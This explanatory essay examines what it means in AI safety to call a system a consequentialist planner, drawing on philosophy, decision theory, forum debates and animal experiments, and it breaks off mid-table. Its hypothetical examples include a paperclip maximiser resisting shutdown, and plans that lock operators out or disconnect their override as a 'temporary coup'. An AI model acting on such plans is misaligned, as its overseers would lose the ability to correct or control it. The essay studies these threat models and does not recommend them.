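# Consequentialist agents in AI safety: judging whether a system plans over its effects on the world

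## What it means to call an AI system consequentialist

In AI safety, a consequentialist agent is a system that selects its outputs because of the outcomes it predicts they will bring about. Many worries about advanced AI depend on a system choosing its outputs in this way. According to Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, strategies such as resisting shutdown or deceiving the programmers arise from some degree of this kind of selection, together with some understanding of the domains involved. The word "consequentialist" also has older meanings in moral philosophy and decision theory that are easy to confuse with this one, and a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

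### A forecast and a route

A driver's phone might have two services. One forecasts travel times, so when the driver enters a road and an hour, it shows an estimate such as "40 minutes". The other gives directions to a destination the driver enters. Both may use the same traffic data, and even the same underlying software.

A travel-time forecast and the destination set in a route service differ in where a mistake would lie. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the difference in her book *Intention*, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes at length. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the word on the list wouldn't correct it. If the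 detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes. The forecast is like those notes, because it was wrong if the drive takes an hour instead of 40 minutes. The destination is like the shopping list. If the car ends up at the wrong ferry terminal, the directions were at fault.

The route service illustrates most of this subject's vocabulary. It is an agent, meaning a system that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings. Its actions are directions, such as "take the next exit". An outcome is a state of the world that results from an action, such as the car being at the terminal at ten past nine. A policy is the rule that turns what the system observes (position, traffic, destination) into what it does, whether an engineer wrote the rule or a training process produced it. A world model is the system's internal representation of how things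 change, including in response to its own actions, so the route service's model has to predict things like when the car will arrive if it takes the bridge. The forecasting service needs a world model too, but it doesn't go on to compare several such predictions and issue the direction that leads to the best outcome.

A utility function gives "best" a definite meaning by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An action's expected utility is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes on eight mornings out of ten and 80 minutes on the other two, and the back road always takes 42. For a driver who dislikes every minute in the car equally, the motorway is best because it averages 40 minutes. A driver whose ferry leaves in an hour should choose the back road, since the motorway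 would make them miss it on two mornings out of ten.

| Travel time | Chance by motorway | Chance by back road | Utility, first driver | Utility, ferry driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.8 | 0 | −30 | 100 |
| 42 minutes | 0 | 1 | −42 | 95 |
| 80 minutes | 0.2 | 0 | −80 | 0 |

For the first driver, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−80) = −40, against −42 for the back road, so the service picks the motorway. For the ferry driver, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, against 95 for the back road, so the service picks the back road. The roads, probabilities and world model are the same in both cases, and both drivers rank the three travel times in the same order, with 30 minutes best and 80 worst. That order alone doesn't determine which gamble to take, which is why, according to Arbital, a coherent agent with uncertain forecasts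 needs a utility function and not merely a preference ordering.

### Consequentialism as a moral theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines ethical consequentialism as the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. These may be the consequences of the act itself or, in some versions, of its motive or of a general rule that requires it. The best-known version is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which holds that an act is right if and only if it produces the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain.

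The theory is older than the word "consequentialism", which Anscombe coined in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) for a view she thought shallow. She objected to Sidgwick's claim that people are as responsible for the effects they merely foresee as for the effects they intend. She imagined a man who supports a child and must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end the support. Under Sidgwick's doctrine, he has to weigh the child's loss against the disgraceful act as though he had chosen to abandon the child. She argued that he would then consider only consequences and ignore the badness of the act itself. She contrasted this with an ethic that forbids certain acts, such as killing the innocent, whatever the consequences.

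Sandis (2020), in *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe*, notes that the philosophers Anscombe attacked as "consequentialists" soon adopted the label with pride. He also discusses a dispute over whether she meant by it what people mean now. She did not apply it to Mill, but she did apply it to W. D. Ross, who thought that acts could be wrong in themselves, because he allowed sufficiently good consequences to outweigh the wrong. So the term is used loosely even within ethics. Someone may hold that good enough consequences could justify any act without holding that the right act is always the one with the best consequences.

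The most important distinction for judging a machine is between a criterion of rightness and a procedure for deciding. A standard complaint against utilitarianism is that nobody can calculate all the consequences of every act for every person for all time. Most of its defenders reply that they never proposed this calculation as a decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the theory to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball although golfers don't compute forces before they swing. It also compares the theory to investing, where total return is the criterion of a good investment but the best procedure may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone. Many utilitarians add that most people shouldn't calculate consequences in most circumstances, because they would make mistakes. Ord (2005), in a thesis on this reply, raises the possibility that it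 commits a consequentialist to giving up calculation altogether.

In AI safety, "consequentialist" describes how a system chooses its actions. A person who tells the truth out of habit acts rightly according to ethical consequentialism if doing so happens to have the best results available. But they are not acting as a consequentialist agent in the AI safety sense, because they did not predict the results to decide what to say.

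The reverse can also happen. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills him. A moral theory that judges acts by their actual consequences implies that she acted wrongly, though perhaps blamelessly, while one that judges them by their foreseeable consequences does not. The crash has no bearing on how she chose her act. She bought the ticket because she predicted that it would get him home, which is all the AI-safety sense of "consequentialist" requires.

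### Consequentialism as an assumption about choice

Decision theorists use "consequentialism" for the assumption that consequences should entirely explain behaviour, whether or not the choice is a moral one. The economist Peter Hammond based an argument on this assumption in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) and returned to the argument, with ethics in view, in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). Hammond points out that the statistician Leonard Savage had built the assumption into his definition of an act as a mapping from states of the world to consequences. Suppose the coast road and the valley road get a driver to the terminal at the same time in every possible state of the traffic, and arrival times are the only consequences considered. Under Savage's definition, the driver then has no reason to prefer either road.

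Hammond works with decision trees. Some branch points are choices for the decision maker and some are chance events, and each path through the tree ends in a consequence. A "behaviour norm" specifies which choices are acceptable at every decision point. He puts three conditions on the norm:

1. It covers every possible finite tree.
2. Its recommendation at a given point stays the same whether one treats that point as a late stage of a long problem or as the start of a new one.
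3. If two trees offer the same set of achievable probability distributions over consequences, then following the norm leads to the same distributions in both.

The third condition, the consequentialist one, is that dividing a decision into steps should not affect the result if the achievable outcomes stay the same. For example, a driver might choose among three routes before leaving home, or might first decide whether to take the motorway and, if not, choose between the other two routes at a later junction. The same outcomes are achievable either way, so the driver should end up in the same place.

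Hammond shows that behaviour meeting these conditions reveals a complete ranking of gambles, and that the ranking obeys a rule called independence. If gamble *p* ranks above gamble *q*, then a coin toss between *p* and any third gamble *r* ranks above a coin toss between *q* and *r*. Independence is controversial among decision theorists, so it matters that Hammond derives it instead of assuming it.

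The conditions still don't guarantee a utility function. Take a traveller who cares first about the chance of catching the early ferry, and looks at the chance of catching the late one only to break ties. Offered a 50% chance of each ferry, or a 50.01% chance of the early one and otherwise no ferry at all, this traveller takes the second. Such a ranking satisfies all three conditions, and no assignment of numbers to the outcomes reproduces it through expected utility. Hammond excludes it with a fourth condition, continuity, which requires that a choice the norm accepts all along a converging series of probabilities should remain acceptable at the limit. With all four in place, behaviour must maximise

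$$U(p)=\sum_{y} p(y)\,v(y)$$

where *p(y)* is the probability of consequence *y* and *v(y)* is its utility. It is the sum from the table of routes.

Nothing in this argument describes a mechanism. Hammond's norm is a pattern of acceptable choices, and a system could conform to the pattern by planning, by habit or by reading the answers out of a book. He also concedes that the doctrine turns into a tautology if one may keep widening the list of consequences until it includes everything relevant, and that it acquires meaning only relative to some specific domain of consequences. (A close relative is the claim that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function.)

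### Consequentialism as a description of how a system selects actions

Arbital defines a consequentialist, in the AI-safety sense, as a system that "does action X because X is forecasted to lead to preferred outcome Y". Under this definition, the forecast must produce the action. Suppose an engineer works out the best route for every hour of the week and stores the answers in a table. On an ordinary Tuesday, the table and a live route planner give identical directions. If a bridge on the route closes overnight, the planner sends the car another way once it receives the update, but the table still sends it to the bridge. The table stores the results of the engineer's forecasting and does none of its own. This makes it similar to the systems Arbital calls pseudo-consequentialist, which behave as if they chose by consequences but contain no explicit forecast of them.

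The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is a larger number of paperclips. People often predict that such a system would improve its own intelligence if it had the means. Arbital finds four assumptions behind that prediction:

1. The system can forecast the consequences of the policies "self-improve" and "don't try to self-improve".
2. The forecasts come out as more paperclips eventually for the first policy, and fewer for the second.
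3. The system ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.
4. The system outputs the immediate action that it predicts will lead to more paperclips.

Separating the four assumptions is useful because each can fail while the others hold. The first fails for a system that has a detailed model of factories but no model of its own software, because it cannot forecast the effects of improving itself. The second fails if a botched modification would probably wreck the system, in which case a competent paperclip maximiser would not modify itself. The third fails for a system that ranks outcomes by the number of clips finished before this evening, since it may have little to gain from a long programme of self-improvement. The fourth fails for a system like the travel-time service, which might forecast outcomes very well and even rank them, but only prints a report because nothing connects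 the ranking to its actions. So the argument "it wants paperclips, therefore it will make itself smarter" relies on three claims about the system's abilities and internal connections as well as one about its goal.

#### Backward chaining

To find an action that leads to a preferred outcome, a system can work forwards from the actions available now and predict where each one leads, as the route service does when it compares two roads. It can also use backward chaining, which starts from the outcome, looks for an event that would bring it about, then looks for something that would bring about that event, and so on until it reaches an action available now.

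A driver wants to get a car onto the ten o'clock ferry. The car will be aboard if it is on the ramp by 9:45, and it will be there in time if it crosses the toll bridge before 9:20. It can cross if the toll tag has credit. The tag is empty, so the plan starts with topping it up, which the driver can do from home. Topping up the tag, crossing the bridge and reaching the ramp are instrumental goals, worth pursuing only because they help to reach something else. An observer who saw only the first step, a small card payment, would have trouble guessing that the driver's goal was to catch a ferry.

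Backward chaining is one technique among several, and a system that never uses it can still be a consequentialist agent.

#### Planning within one domain and across several

Many narrow AI programs already fit the definition. A chess program that searches far ahead chooses each move by the expected result of that move and the likely replies, which makes it a consequentialist over the board. Its world model contains only positions and legal moves, so its search can't find a plan to tire out its opponent or get itself more computing time. More skill at chess would not change this as long as the model stays the same.

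Human planning is not limited to one domain. In Arbital's example, a person makes a chess move to help win a game, which helps win a tournament with prize money. The money pays for a rental car, which the person drives to the supermarket to buy milk. The entry calls this cross-domain consequentialism a critical aspect of human intelligence, and says a machine that could learn many domains and plan across them would be starting to be "a consequentialist about the real world".

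The difference is in how much a system plans over, which is separate from whether it acts in a game or in the real world. The route service affects real cars, yet it plans over little besides roads and arrival times. If its developers added toll accounts and ferry bookings to its model, and let it make payments, it could find the breakfast top-up by itself. Calling a system consequentialist without naming the domain therefore leaves out much of the information. It is more useful to say "this system plans over these outcomes, using these actions".

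### Why the description implies nothing about morality

A consequentialist agent can have any goal. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, and moral philosophy has a similar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, and classes this absurd theory as consequentialist because it makes rightness depend only on consequences. Some philosophers narrow the definition to exclude such cases. There is no reason to do so in AI safety, because a machine that planned competently to increase the number of goats would still be a planner, and its plans could affect people.

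Some philosophers think this picture of agency is too thin. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, discuss what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine finds efficient means to whatever ends its designers specify. Russell would replace the fixed objective with a machine that is uncertain what people's objectives are and tries to find out. Wright and Sparks go further. They think a machine that pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent, however good it is at reaching them, and that we won't solve the problem of aligning AI with moral values until machines can also reason about which ends are worth having. They may be right about what designers should aim for, but that doesn't affect whether a system counts as consequentialist. A machine that pursues pointless ends can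 still select its actions by forecasting outcomes, and so can a machine built on Russell's plan, which looks for actions that will serve objectives it is unsure of.

A system can also apply utilitarian ethics without planning over its effects, or while planning badly. Suppose developers train a language model to judge acts as a utilitarian would. Given a story about a lie, it answers "wrong" because that answer fits the pattern of its training examples. Its verdicts are about the consequences of the acts it judges, but it need not choose them by predicting what the verdicts themselves will cause. Now suppose an assistant does choose its actions by forecasting human welfare, but its world model contains large errors. It would be a consequentialist agent with an admirable goal, but it would plan badly. A chess program with no moral views would easily beat it at chess, and the assistant might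 do less good than a simple set of rules that a utilitarian had written in advance.

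## Deciding what counts as an outcome

To judge whether a system plans over outcomes, we first have to decide what counts as an outcome. If anything can count, then every system perfectly pursues some outcome, and the judgement can't separate systems that plan from systems that don't.

### The robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in 2018, using the example of a robot that only twitches. The robot forecasts nothing, and nobody watching it would think it was trying to achieve something. Yet its behaviour maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, restates how to construct such a function, which is to assign a 1 if the system does what it in fact does in each situation.

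Let *h* be a complete history of what the robot observes and does. Let $h_t$ be the part of that history before step *t*, let $a_t$ be the action at step *t*, and let π be the robot's policy. The steps are those at which the robot has the power to act. Then

$$U(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_t=\pi(h_t) \text{ at every step } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For this robot, π(*h*<sub>t</sub>) is "twitch" whatever has happened so far, so *U* is 1 for histories in which it always twitches and 0 for all others. The robot is certain to score 1, the maximum. The same construction works for a chess program, or for a rock whose policy is to do nothing.

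Even a robot whose motors are driven by a random number generator can be described as maximising a utility function, because one can wait until it has finished, then assign 1 to the exact sequence of twitches that occurred and 0 to every other sequence. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the point to every object in the universe, since each one perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

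A twitching robot would need a different utility function to be dangerous in the way a common reply suggests, by seizing resources in order to go on twitching. Suppose the robot twitches once a second and its battery lasts 100 seconds. If it spent ten seconds plugging itself in, it would run for 1,000 seconds and could twitch 990 times.

| Utility function | Twitches until the battery dies | Stops to plug itself in |
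|---|---|---|
| One point for each twitch | 100 | 990 |
| 1 if it twitches at every step, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that planned to maximise its total number of twitches would head for the socket. Shah's robot stays where it is, so it doesn't maximise that total. The trouble is that every system maximises at least one utility function, even if it fails to maximise many others, and anyone can construct that function by copying the system's policy.

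Shah was responding to an argument about AI risk. Coherence theorems show that an agent whose choices avoid certain kinds of self-defeat behaves as if it maximised expected utility, and some readers had concluded that a sufficiently intelligent machine must pursue goals. But the twitching robot maximises expected utility too, so the conclusion needs a further premise about which utility functions machines will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has since supplied such a premise. He argues that training usually scores systems on later results, so it weeds out those that prefer to run in circles. He may well be right, but this is a claim about how people build AI systems, and it doesn't follow from the theorems.

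### Leaving out the system's own actions

The function that fits the twitching robot refers to the robot's actions. If we forbid functions from referring to actions, a claim about what a system pursues can turn out to be false.

Suppose two rooms each contain two buttons and a lamp that is off. In the first room the left button lights the lamp and the right button does nothing. In the second room it's the other way round. A robot that knows the wiring visits both rooms and presses one button in each. The only outcome we consider is whether the lamp is on when the robot leaves, so a utility function consists of two numbers, *v*(on) and *v*(off).

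Take a robot that always presses the left button. It leaves the first lamp on and the second lamp off. Its choice in the first room maximises *v* only if

$$v(\text{on}) \ge v(\text{off})$$

and its choice in the second room maximises *v* only if

$$v(\text{off}) \ge v(\text{on}).$$

Both hold only if the two numbers are equal. So this robot has no preference about the lamp, and anyone who said it was trying to light lamps was wrong. A robot that presses left in the first room and right in the second could have *v*(on) greater than *v*(off). (Every behaviour also maximises a function that gives all outcomes the same number, so the claim has to include a strict preference.)

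One way to bring the triviality back is to choose the outcomes after watching the robot. If we may count "on in the first room" and "off in the second room" as the preferred outcomes, the left-pressing robot is a perfect maximiser again, even though our description leaves out which button it presses. The function that fits every object in the universe works the same way, since it refers only to consequences.

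Outcomes can also be described in too much detail. If the robot keeps a log of the buttons it presses, the full physical state of the room afterwards includes the log, and a ranking of final states can favour logs that read "left, left". For this reason, Shah has doubted that restricting the ranking to states of the world is enough, unless the states are very coarse and cover only features that people care about. A commenter on a later essay, *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, goes further, arguing that because the laws of physics are reversible, a sufficiently detailed state determines the history that led to it, so a ranking of states can imitate any ranking of histories.

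The outcome variables should therefore be few and coarse, and whoever makes the claim should fix them beforehand. However, some ordinary preferences don't fit such a list. AI Impacts gives the example of a traveller who buys a return ticket to Paris. The traveller ends up back home with less money, as if the airline had tricked them into going in a circle, but they wanted the trip. If the only variables were their final location and bank balance, buying the ticket would look like a mistake. Shah doesn't think we can simply assume that an AI system's preferences are about snapshots of the world, because that is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

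### Rewriting a moral rule as a ranking

Moral philosophers argue about the same move, which they call consequentialising. It means taking a theory that judges acts by something besides their consequences and rewriting it as a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. Two of its best-known defenders, James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, take whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and make the ranking of outcomes depend on it.

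"Do not lie" is a good test. A first attempt would rank outcomes by the number of lies they contain, with fewer lies ranked higher. That gives the wrong verdict when Ann can prevent two other people from lying by telling one lie herself. The total favours the lie and the rule forbids it. So the description of an outcome has to include who lied, and each person needs a separate ranking, with Ann's putting Ann's lies at the bottom. It has to include when, too, because the rule also forbids Ann to lie today in order to stop herself from lying twice tomorrow. For a person *i* who is choosing at time *t*, the ranking comes from

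$$V_{i,t}(w)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i \text{ lies at time } t \text{ in outcome } w\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As long as an honest option is available, "do not lie" and "bring about an outcome with the highest *V*" permit the same acts. Like the twitching robot's function, *V* assigns 1 to histories in which the agent behaved in the specified way.

Dreier concluded that the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is less deep than it appears. He thought the question worth arguing about was whether everyone shares a single ranking of outcomes or each agent has their own.

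Portmore had a different reason to consequentialise. People find ethical consequentialism attractive because it's hard to see how bringing about the best available outcome could be wrong, but they are repelled because it seems to permit acts like killing one person to prevent two killings. If the ranking of outcomes can differ from person to person, a theory can hold that it's never wrong to bring about the best available outcome and still forbid such killings. Portmore denies that this merely changes the notation, since two theories can agree on which acts are wrong and still disagree about what makes them wrong.

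Two AI assistants can avoid lying in different ways. One might pass every draft through a filter that deletes falsehoods, without predicting what any draft would lead to. Another might forecast the results of each possible reply and rank every result that includes its own lie below every result that doesn't. The two could give identical answers for years, but only the second selects its outputs by their predicted outcomes. For that description to fit, "outcome" has to include the assistant's own conduct.

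Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories cannot be rewritten in this way. If they all could, ethical consequentialism would exclude nothing. Brown takes consequentialism's commitment to maximising the good to require one ranking of outcomes for everybody. He splits the commitment into three conditions and finds moral theories that violate each.

The condition he calls agent neutrality excludes "do not lie" as Ann and Bill understand it. Suppose we describe outcomes only by who lied. Given a choice between an outcome in which only Ann lies and one in which only Bill lies, the rule requires Ann to choose the second and Bill to choose the first, and no shared ranking can put each outcome above the other.

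Another condition is that there are no moral dilemmas. In any ranking of finitely many outcomes, at least one outcome has nothing ranked above it, so a maximiser always has something permissible to do. A theory fails this condition if, under it, someone who has made two incompatible promises does wrong whichever one they keep.

Brown's remaining condition, dominance, concerns consistency between choices. For example, no ranking can produce a theory that requires A when the options are A and B, B when they are B and C, and C when they are C and A.

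Dreier can accept the point about Ann and Bill, because he never claimed that everyone shares a ranking. But personal rankings don't solve the problem of the two promises, since each ranking still has something at the top. Treating "choosing A when B was available" and "choosing A when C was available" as different outcomes removes the circle of A, B and C, but it also brings back the tautology that Hammond conceded.

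Complexity may not exclude these artificial rankings. According to a remark in *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum discussions, a rule-based policy can be recast as a criterion over histories of the universe, but the criterion's length would be around $2^{10^{80}}$, far too long for any computer to store. That estimate looks wrong for a policy that runs on a real machine, because one can write the criterion by taking the policy's own program and adding a line that compares its output with what the system did.

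A better complaint is that the criterion is no shorter than the policy. You need to know everything the system does before you can write the criterion down, so you can't use it to predict anything new. "This robot prefers the lamp on" is only a few words long, and you can use it to predict which button the robot will press in a hundred rooms with different wiring. The reply to Shah that accepts that every object in the universe can be modelled as a maximiser makes a similar distinction. It argues that when modelling something this way is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to the person modelling it.

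### What happens along the way

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the choice of outcomes more precise by distinguishing two kinds of preferences. The first kind is purely about the state of the world after a course of action has finished, typically long after. The second kind may depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action. He first called the second kind "preferences over trajectories", a trajectory being the whole sequence of states the world passes through, but changed the wording because it confused readers. Preferences of the first kind can concern more than one date. For example, a system that cares what the universe is like in both 3000 and 4000 has preferences purely about future states if its plan will be complete by 3000.

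Byrnes adapts an example from Yudkowsky in which a restaurant customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. If the customer's preferences are about which pizza they end up with, they are wasting money. But the same swaps and payments would make sense if the customer doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, in which case they are "buying cheap entertainment", as Byrnes puts it.

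He then applies the distinction to AI, using the example of a paperclip maximiser that people can keep under control. The system scores each possible plan on how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

The first concept is about the future state. The second isn't, and some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose the system has three plans:

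- Plan A: run the factory within the limits its operators set.
- Plan B: lock the operators out for good and convert everything to paperclip production.
- Plan C: lock them out for ten years, then hand control back.

The table gives each plan a paperclip score and two different control scores, with the averages weighting paperclips and control equally.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
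| Paperclips in the end | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Humans in control in the end | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Humans in control throughout | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average, using control in the end | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Average, using control throughout | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A system that scored only paperclips would choose B. If it also preferred that humans be in control in the end, it would choose C, a temporary coup. It would choose A only if the score covered the intervening ten years. Byrnes makes the same contrast, noting that a system can satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" by disempowering people now and restoring their power much later.

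The weights matter as well. If paperclips get a share *k* of the weight and control throughout gets the rest, plan A scores

$$0.6k+(1-k)=1-0.4k$$

while plan B scores *k*. Plan B overtakes once *k* is greater than 1/1.4, or about 0.71. So it isn't enough to know that control appears somewhere in the score. An evaluator also has to know how many paperclips it would take to outweigh it.

Byrnes concludes that a system can have preferences about future states and about other things at once, as people do. He doesn't claim to have a finished design. He considers it a hard, open question how the system would learn the concept of humans remaining in control, and what it would do in strange situations where that concept breaks down. In an added note, he says there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI to act on preferences about the distant future, and he criticises people who think we can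 build one that never does.

#### Whether a trajectory is a consequence

The first commenter on the essay objected to the terminology, arguing that preferences over trajectories are still preferences about consequences in the physical world, and so might even be the purest form of consequentialism. The commenter also cited work by the researcher Alex Turner as finding that such preferences would lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states.

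The objection is right about the mechanism, because Byrnes's paperclip system must predict whether the operators will stay in control while a plan runs before it can score that plan. So it's still a consequentialist agent in the AI-safety sense. Scoring the whole course of a plan rather than only its end changes which plans the system chooses, but it still forecasts and compares them. An evaluator who found that a system had preferences about its own conduct would be wrong to infer that it had stopped planning.

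The same commenter had a further objection that I think does more damage to the simple contrast between states and trajectories.

 

Whether people are in control depends on what would happen if they chose differently, and a record of what did happen may not show that. Imagine two weeks in which the operators give no orders and the factory produces the same number of paperclips. The override works in the first week, but the system has disconnected it in the second, so the operators have control only in the first. To count control as an outcome, an evaluator would have to include a variable such as "the override would work if someone used it".

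### What Yudkowsky meant by the word

People who use "consequentialist" in AI safety mostly got the term from Yudkowsky, so it matters whether he had preferences purely about future states in mind. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that aligning future AI will be very hard, but he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because they disagree about consequentialist preferences. Byrnes reads Yudkowsky as expecting powerful AI to care only about how the future turns out, and thinks several of Yudkowsky's other beliefs follow from this expectation.

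A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* replied that Byrnes had oversimplified Yudkowsky's words and lost an important subtlety. In the passages Byrnes had linked, the commenter found no prediction that all of a superintelligence's preferences would be over future outcomes.

The critics' case rests partly on the essay that contains the pizza example. In that essay, Yudkowsky usually states what the person in each example wants before he calls a choice incoherent. A hospital administrator, for instance, cares only about the total number of lives saved. Yudkowsky also allows that someone might value a comfortable feeling of certainty during the decision itself. He doesn't call that preference mathematically improper, but he thinks it's a bad thing to put first when lives are at stake.

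Another critic went further and attributed to Yudkowsky the view that smart AI systems will have preferences over whole worlds, meaning complete histories of a universe. Such a preference could be for diamonds in one era and paperclips in a later one. On this reading, "consequentialist" refers to the search for actions that bring about a preferred world. The critic said Byrnes should use another word for his narrower idea and suggested "farfuturepumping".

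Byrnes replied by pointing to other texts, including Yudkowsky's argument about an AI that wants whatever future states its human overseer would want. Such an AI might resist shutdown, study the overseer to learn their preferences, and then bring about the states they preferred. Byrnes pointed out that this argument works only if the AI's preferences are purely about future states, because an AI that also cared about obeying its overseer in the meantime could behave quite differently. He guessed, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky would give the right answer if asked directly what a utility function can be about, but hadn't applied that answer to the rest of his thinking. Byrnes also changed his own article so that its question could be read as "Why might someone expect pure consequentialism?"

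Some further evidence counts against Byrnes's reading. Formal papers on building an AI that accepts correction, including work from Yudkowsky's institute, had defined utility over histories that include actions and observations. After a reader corrected him, Byrnes acknowledged that one of the methods he had discussed wasn't limited to future states. So the formal work allowed for more kinds of preference than some of the informal arguments did, and we can't settle what Yudkowsky assumed in one by quoting the other.

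A commenter in *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained Yudkowsky's term as means-ends reasoning, or selecting policies based on their predicted consequences. Neither this explanation nor Arbital's definition specifies whether the outcome has to come after the plan is over. Someone who reads that advanced AI will be consequentialist should therefore check whether the writer means only that it will plan, or is making the much stronger claim that it will also be indifferent to everything that happens before the plan is complete.

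### A checklist

Anyone who claims that a system plans over outcomes should be able to answer four questions before looking at its behaviour.

1. Which variables describe the outcome? "Arrival time at the ferry terminal" will do. "The state of the world" won't, because it includes traces of everything the system did.
2. What is the time horizon? The outcome might be the state of things at the end of the task, a century later, or at every moment in between. Plan C in the paperclip example looks excellent or terrible depending on the answer.
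3. What is the scope? A route service might plan over one car's journey or over traffic in the whole town, and the same direction can be good for the car and bad for the town.
4. Is the system's own conduct among the variables? If it is, the claim should name the conduct, such as lying or overriding an operator, and give its weight against the other variables. A description copied from whatever the system happens to do doesn't count.

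For the route service, a complete claim might be that it picks directions to get this car to the terminal as early as possible this morning, whatever the effect on other traffic, and treats two routes with the same predicted arrival time as equally good. That claim would be false if the service kept sending drivers past a particular petrol station when it predicted that another road would be five minutes faster.

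## Testing whether behaviour changes when its effects change

If a claim specifies which outcome variables a system plans over, an experimenter can test it by changing how the system's actions affect those variables and checking whether its behaviour changes. Animal psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1980s, and AI researchers have more recently based a formal definition of an agent on a similar idea.

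### Goals and habits in rats

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it, or because it has pressed so often that the sight of the lever triggers the press. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), goal-directed control, habit or both together can produce the same action, which makes it hard to tell by watching which is at work.

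Outcome devaluation is a common way to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) cites Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiments among the key early findings. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unattractive, and then gives the lever back without delivering any food. In the version that *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* describes, trained rats had free access to sugar solution for half an hour on each of three days. Each day, half also got an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the other half got saline. The rats then got the lever back for two ten-minute tests.

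A rat that presses to get the sugar should now press less, while one that presses from habit should keep pressing as before, because nothing bad has happened to it as a result of pressing.

The test depends on withholding the food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to avoid sucrose pellets pressed a lever about as much as control rats when pressing produced no pellets. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the controls. So these rats could change their behaviour, but only after pressing had produced the pellets they now avoided.

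In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that gave different foods, and had just eaten their fill of one food. For the first five minutes neither lever gave any food, yet the rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten. They couldn't have learned to do this from new experience at the levers, so they must have combined what they knew about which lever produced which food with how much they now wanted each one.

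Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. An experimenter can also change which action leads to it, and *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains that researchers classify behaviour as goal-directed if it responds to a relevant change of either kind. Both changes are worth testing, because a system may handle one more easily than the other. *Predictive representations* discusses systems that store a summary of where they usually end up from each starting point and look up what those places are worth now. Such a system can pass a devaluation test without working out again where its actions lead. But if its actions start to lead somewhere else, the summary is out of date and the system has to relearn it.

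### A definition built on adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

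The twitching robot fails this test too, because it goes on twitching whatever an experimenter makes the twitches do.

### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* works through an example in which a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

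A mouse that chooses right can succeed by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. So

$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70$$

and, for a mouse that chooses left,

$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{left})=(1-p)q+p(1-q)=0.225+0.075=0.30.$$

The advantage of choosing right is the difference between the two, which simplifies to

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

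This changes sign if either *p* or *q* crosses one half, and changes back if both do.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
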